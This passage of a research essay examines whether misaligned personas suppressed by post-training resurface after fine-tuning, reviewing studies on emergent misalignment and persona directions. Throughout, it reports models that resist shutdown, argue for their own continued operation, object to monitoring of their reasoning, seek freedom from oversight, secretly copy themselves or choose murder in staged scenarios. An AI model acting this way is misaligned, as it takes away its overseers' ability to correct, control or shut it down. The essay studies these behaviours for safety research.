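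The argument also assumes that post-training changes characters much as unlearning changes facts. Both tend to leave old structure behind, as with the toxic neurons that survived preference training. But a behaviour can also return while the edit that suppressed it stays in place, so its return doesn't prove that training has undone the suppression. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited the weights of five assistant models to make them answer more briefly or stop refusing requests, then fine-tuned them. Its subtitle describes the outcome as behavioural recovery without reversal of the weight edit. The fine-tuning data deliberately included some examples that opposed the edits, such as refusals of harmful requests, so the models may have learned the old behaviour in a new way.

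The remaining premise is that undesired characters come from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied this in the Qwen2.5 models in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They found a direction for the misaligned character by subtracting a model's average internal activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The direction was already readable in the base model, where a classifier reached an AUC of about 0.89, meaning it would correctly rank a pair of misaligned and aligned answers about 89% of the time. Because recent pretraining data may already contain text written by AI assistants, Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the direction predates post-training.

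All three premises therefore have some support, but the conclusion combines two claims. The first, that an undesired character remains in the weights, is hardly in doubt, since a model that can write a convincing villain must have learned what villains are like. The second is that the character comes back as a forgotten fact does, because training revives something that suppression left intact. This claim is harder to establish because characters differ from facts in several ways.

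### Independent facts and correlated traits

Deeb and Roger could test for recall because one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. Character traits are not independent in this way. In ordinary writing, people who are cruel to animals are often cruel to other people too, so a model trained on one kind of cruelty could infer the other. If fine-tuning on one trait brings out another, the model may have generalised rather than recalled the second trait.

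In an example from *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that the training data did not mention. The fine-tuned model objected to people monitoring its reasoning, asked for persistent memory and said it deserved moral consideration. Some of the strongest shifts concerned shutdown, the deletion of its weights and changes to its persona. Two open-weight models shifted in the same directions, but less. The shifts were mostly in stated preferences, and the models acted on them only when the researchers prompted them to.

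The new objections to shutdown may have come from a self-protective character that post-training suppressed and the fine-tuning revived, or GPT-4.1 may have inferred them from what people usually write about conscious beings. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the preferences appear together in ordinary text.

What a dataset might teach is also hard to tell from reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the data identified a behaviour it induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The criteria for inclusion were fairly loose, since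 a dataset only had to raise the behaviour above the model's normal range and produce at least three answers that showed it. Even so, an experimenter who saw resistance to shutdown appear after such training could easily mistake it for the return of an old character, because nothing in the data seems to teach it.

Careful design can solve part of this problem. The characters that Hahm and colleagues invented, such as Ducky, combine unrelated traits, so a model cannot infer one from another. Researchers could test relearning the same way. Suppose they invent a character with 100 arbitrary preferences, each between two options. They teach a model the character, train it out, and then retrain the model on 50 of the preferences. A model that had never learned the character would match about half of the other 50 by chance, so a much higher score would indicate recall.

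This would work only for invented characters. The traits of a malicious character from pretraining are already correlated, and no choice of test questions can make them independent. For such characters, researchers still need the comparison with a model that has never been malicious.

### How little it takes to specify a character

Facts and characters also differ in how much information the new training data would have to supply. Suppose, for illustration, a model has unlearned 1,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely answers. Each answer carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so together they carry 2,000 bits. If the model recovers the answers after training on new data that contains none of this information, they must have been in its weights.

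Now suppose that a model can play a million characters, and that any of them is equally likely to be the one it adopts as the assistant. Picking out a particular one takes

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits

Fine-tuning can easily supply that much information. If the malicious character is twice as likely as the alternatives to produce each example, then each example provides one bit of evidence, and an ideal learner would need about 20 examples. Real training is much less efficient, but a few thousand examples could still supply the information many times over.

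How strongly a fast return supports storage depends on a ratio:

P(fast return | stored) / P(fast return | not stored)

Fast return is strong evidence that a model had stored a set of independent facts, but weak evidence that it had stored a character. A model that does not know hundreds of answers will almost never guess most of them, so the probability of fast return without storage is close to zero for facts. For characters that probability may be large, since several experiments have made ordinary assistants malicious with a few thousand examples. Suppose that a suppressed character returned quickly 95% of the time and that a model with no such history learned it equally quickly 80% of the time. Fast return would then be only about 1.2 times as likely in the model with the suppressed character.

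Several experiments suggest that it really does take very little to select a character. In *Consciousness Cluster*, telling the original GPT-4.1 in its prompt to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning had, but much more strongly. The prompt changed no weights at all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work by Turner, Soligo and their colleagues in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and a rank-1 adapter changes a layer by

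ΔW = b·aᵀ

where a and b are vectors. The change can only respond to one pattern in the layer's input and push the output along one direction.

Drake and Eberstadt found that smaller updates could cause more misalignment than larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four sizes. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with the smallest adapter, 1.3% with the largest, and about 0.3% when all the weights were trained. They suggest that a large update can learn a specialised way of writing insecure code, while a small one lacks the capacity and instead brings out a character already in the model. However, this pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B models, and training all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice still made it misaligned about 22% of the time.

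A good objection to the information argument is that twenty bits are enough to pick a character only if the model already has descriptions of a million characters, each containing far more than 20 bits. A fast return therefore suggests that the model had stored something, but any model trained on web text would be expected to have a description of a villain. It remains unclear whether a model that has acted as the villain keeps something more, such as a tendency to adopt that character again. Rehearsal priming is better evidence on this point than speed alone, because it depends on how long a model practised the behaviour.

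### Ignorance and understanding

Unlearning hazardous knowledge is meant to leave a model ignorant of certain facts, but developers rarely want an assistant to be ignorant of malice, because it has to recognise scams, explain a dictator's motives and write believable antagonists. Editing a malicious character out of the weights could remove the model's ability to depict one. Developers may therefore want the structures behind such a character to survive post-training.

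The difference is partial, because unlearning knowledge also involves keeping closely related material. A developer who removes facts about dangerous viruses, for example, usually wants to keep the rest of biology. But a model can understand biology without knowing a particular hazardous fact, whereas it is hard to see how it could understand malicious people without being able to represent one.

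The usual test of whether a fact has been removed compares the model with one that never learned it. The test for a character should instead use a model that knows about the character but has never adopted it as the assistant's own, because post-training should remove the connection between the character and the assistant. Like a fact, this connection might be either suppressed or removed.

Results from Drake and Eberstadt suggest that representing a character and acting as it are at least partly separate. When they added the misaligned direction to the base model's internal activity, the model mostly became incoherent, even though the direction could be read from that activity. Adding the same kind of direction to an instruction-trained model could produce coherent misaligned answers. The base model was still capable of such answers, and gave them about 21% of the time after fine-tuning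 on bad medical advice. A relearning test for characters should therefore score how a model answers as itself separately from how well it writes villains on request.

### The return of the good character

Good behaviour also returns quickly, as it did when Wang and colleagues realigned GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning misaligned models on optimistic questions and answers about the future with AI returned alignment to its original level.

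If a fast return proves that a character was stored, the helpful assistant was stored in these models while they behaved maliciously. It would be inconsistent to treat the quick return of malice as a sign of the model's true character and the quick return of helpfulness as only a result of training. The Waluigi effect is a popular but stronger claim that training a model to be good makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Betley and colleagues considered it as an explanation for emergent misalignment and rejected it because base models without such training showed the same tendency.

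The symmetry between good and bad characters supports the general claim that brief fine-tuning tends to suppress characters without removing them. This offers limited reassurance, because it also applies to any character a developer is trying to get rid of. The consequences also differ for the good character, which has to survive every round of fine-tuning that different people may apply to a released model.

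The two characters also usually differ in how much training they have received. A finished assistant has gone through extensive post-training, while researchers typically give it only a few thousand bad examples. The assistant character may return faster simply because the model was trained on it more. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from base models, and they found rehearsal priming for safe answers too.

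### Planted and inherited characters

Researchers planted most of the characters in these experiments by fine-tuning, but developers of real assistants worry more about characters that a model learned in pretraining. Planted material may be easier to remove than what a model learned in pretraining, as the invented birthdays suggested.

However, a planted character may be partly inherited from the base model. If fine-tuning on insecure code amplifies a direction that was already there, then training the character out again tests the suppression of something that predates the fine-tuning. The experiments would then be more relevant to real assistants than they seem.

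A misaligned model only partly resembles its base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared the scores of pretrained and misaligned models question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained one. The correlation between their scores and the pretrained model's averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores could account for roughly 9% of the variation in theirs. The results were similar on 1,414 everyday questions, where three of five models differed significantly. The pretrained model therefore seems to influence which questions get misaligned answers, but the fine-tuning data and other factors must matter more.

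This counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely returns a model to its earlier state. It is weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning selects an inherited character, because a base model can write in the voice of many characters and its average score is a poor measure of any one of them. In the most relevant test, by Tice and colleagues, misalignment from pretraining did not return after fairly mild fine-tuning.

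### Amplification, erosion and collapse

Researchers disagree about whether what returns is a character, as the comparison has assumed so far. According to the amplification account, fine-tuning strengthens a particular malicious character that the model already represents. According to the erosion account, fine-tuning wears away the effects of post-training and leaves something closer to the base model. A third account, persona-model collapse, holds that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct.

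Giordani argues for erosion on the grounds that misaligned models resemble base models. In one test, he had three versions of a Qwen model continue the words "I wish I could". The ordinary assistant concentrated its probability on harmless words such as "help" and "provide", while the base and misaligned models spread theirs over more words, including "control" and "erase". But training that amplified a malicious character would also make such words more likely.

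Drake and Eberstadt distinguished between the two accounts by measuring both changes in the same models. They used two directions in the models' internal activity. The first ran from the base model to the assistant, so movement backwards along it would be erosion. The second was the direction of the misaligned character. The two were nearly at right angles, so a model could move along one without moving along the other. The table shows the results for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B. The movements are cosines, where 1 would mean that the whole change in internal activity pointed in that direction.

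| Training | Towards the base model | Towards the misaligned character | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, adapter | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code, adapter | 0.75 to 0.80 | about 0 | 0.1% |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.75 to 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Secure code, all weights | 0.75 to 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.2% |

All four models moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, but only the one that also moved towards the misaligned character became noticeably misaligned. Erosion was therefore not enough to cause misalignment here. It does not seem to have been necessary either, since the base version, which had no assistant training to lose, gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time after training on insecure code with an adapter. However, Drake and Eberstadt calculated the misaligned direction from models trained in the same way as the one in the first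 row, which favours that row.

They also tested whether the direction causes misalignment. They first added the direction from one model to the internal activity of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. The effect was small, but it appeared in all eight test questions. They then removed the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its misalignment fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

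#### More than one misaligned character

Removing the direction derived from insecure code did not have this effect on the medical model, so the two models were not acting as exactly the same character. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions derived from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice, after correcting for similarities caused by the general shape of the model's activity. Directions from separate runs on insecure code had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity was 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. They conclude that the directions form a partly shared set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites work that found qualitative differences between misaligned fine-tunes.

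Different training data may produce different malicious characters, which complicates any test of whether a character has returned. If a model becomes malicious after training on bad medical advice, is realigned, and then becomes malicious again after training on bad financial advice, the second character may have little in common with the first. Earlier training would be most likely to speed up relearning when the two datasets are medical advice and insecure code, the pair with the greatest overlap.

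Attempts to block misalignment during training also suggest that no single structure contains the character. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that controlled misalignment and prevented fine-tuning from strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, but misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

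Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering its internal activity away from the misaligned direction. This raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, whereas steering along random directions did not raise it. They think the weight updates overcompensated for the steering. If so, a developer who suppresses a character during training could strengthen it, although this result comes from one model family and one kind of advice.

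#### Damage to the representation of characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested the third account by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Each model answered every question ten times per role on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the paper's measure of how consistently a model answered in the same role fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, so most of the loss occurred even with harmless data.

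If these models had simply adopted a villain, they should have answered like one. But when the original models played toxic characters, their scores for care and fairness dropped, while most of the misaligned models still scored high on both. The researchers also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 roles, and calculated

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variation between roles along direction i. PR is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if all of it lies along one. A uniform shift of every role towards a darker character would not change it. In the model's last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original, about seven percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point, and there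 was one training run for each.

Some of this may be ordinary damage from training. On open-ended questions, the coherence of Qwen3-235B's answers fell from 98.8 to 51.2 out of 100 after training on insecure code, and to 45.6 after training on secure code. GPT-4o is the better example, because its answers stayed coherent and it made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same response format. The evidence is also weaker for other harmful data. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the differences between roles grew by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

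Amplification and collapse could occur in the same model. Drake and Eberstadt's experiments show that a specific direction contributes to misalignment, while the questionnaires suggest that the model also becomes worse at keeping any character consistent. To the extent that collapse occurs, it is misleading to say that an old character has returned, because the result is too inconsistent to be a character.

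Some apparent misalignment may involve neither knowledge nor character. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that, under the usual scoring method, a small Qwen model seemed misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. A manual check found that the method had counted several types of answers that did not fit the definition of emergent misalignment. Researchers who use the same scoring in relearning experiments could mistake such answers for a returning character.

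### Resistance to shutdown and correction

The return of a character that resists shutdown or correction would be especially serious, because developers might then be unable to fix the model. A literature search found no experiment that trained this resistance out of a model and then compared relearning it with learning it for the first time. Related studies have trained the resistance into models, measured it, or examined how models lose the effects of training that reduces it.

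De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, come closest, though in two separate experiments. In one, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it in 36 simulated situations involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model scored its behaviour from 1 to 10. In one situation, a user of a university help desk asked only for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it remain available during an account migration. The judge scored this 8 because the model clearly argued for its own preservation, although it did not refuse or deceive anyone. Self-preservation was strongest when the training answers explained the model's stake in continuing. De la Fuente and Conmy did not train the behaviour out again.

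Another experiment used a version of Qwen3-32B trained to answer from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. It measured how often the model chose murder or secretly copied itself elsewhere in staged scenarios. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the benefit without reducing the model's general ability. The benefit lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers. This result resembles the return of misconduct after benign fine-tuning, but the scenarios did not test whether the model would accept shutdown. The experiment also did not compare how quickly the misconduct returned with how quickly a model would first learn it.

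Fine-tuning can also have less predictable effects on how a model responds to correction. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) measured how strongly models resisted instructions from a legitimate operator, such as a company that runs a service based on the model. Fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance, and the effect depended on the subject and on the direction of the instruction. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) fine-tuned models on text about autonomy and self-preservation, but measured how the models conducted conversations, not whether they resisted shutdown.

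Resistance to correction can come from a principled character as well as a malicious one. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model towards either a virtuous character, which valued honesty, justice and its own autonomy, or a subordinate one, which accepted goals set by humans. With more training, the virtuous models increasingly endorsed and showed behaviour such as standing their ground or seeking freedom from constant monitoring. The subordinate models did this least, but users could more easily get them to help with harmful tasks. Resistance to shutdown after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily a sign that a malicious character has returned.

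It is unclear how much resistance current models have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation, one covering 16 major models, and judged the evidence positive but weak. The test situations were extreme, and the models might have been playing a role or following what they took to be instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models still managed to answer later questions, which counted as resistance, but the paper argues that most of the results for twelve other models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

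*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' resistance to replacement depended heavily on the wording of the test. Resistance rose by five percentage points when the prompt described the successor as a competitor. Describing it as a fine-tuned version of the same model lowered resistance by 8.7 points in one Qwen3 model and 16.5 in another. An explicit command to accept replacement reduced resistance in the first model by 44.5 points, but 32.1% remained. The paper interprets the remainder as a robust objective that competes with safety instructions. Sensitivity to how the prompt describes the successor would also fit a model playing a character with a sense of its own identity.

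A proper relearning test now seems feasible with small models. Researchers could start with a self-preserving model like the one de la Fuente and Conmy made, train it to accept shutdown, and give the same training to a copy that had never been self-preserving. They could then fine-tune both on new data and compare how quickly each began to resist shutdown. The copy would serve as the matched control that the experiment by He and colleagues lacked.
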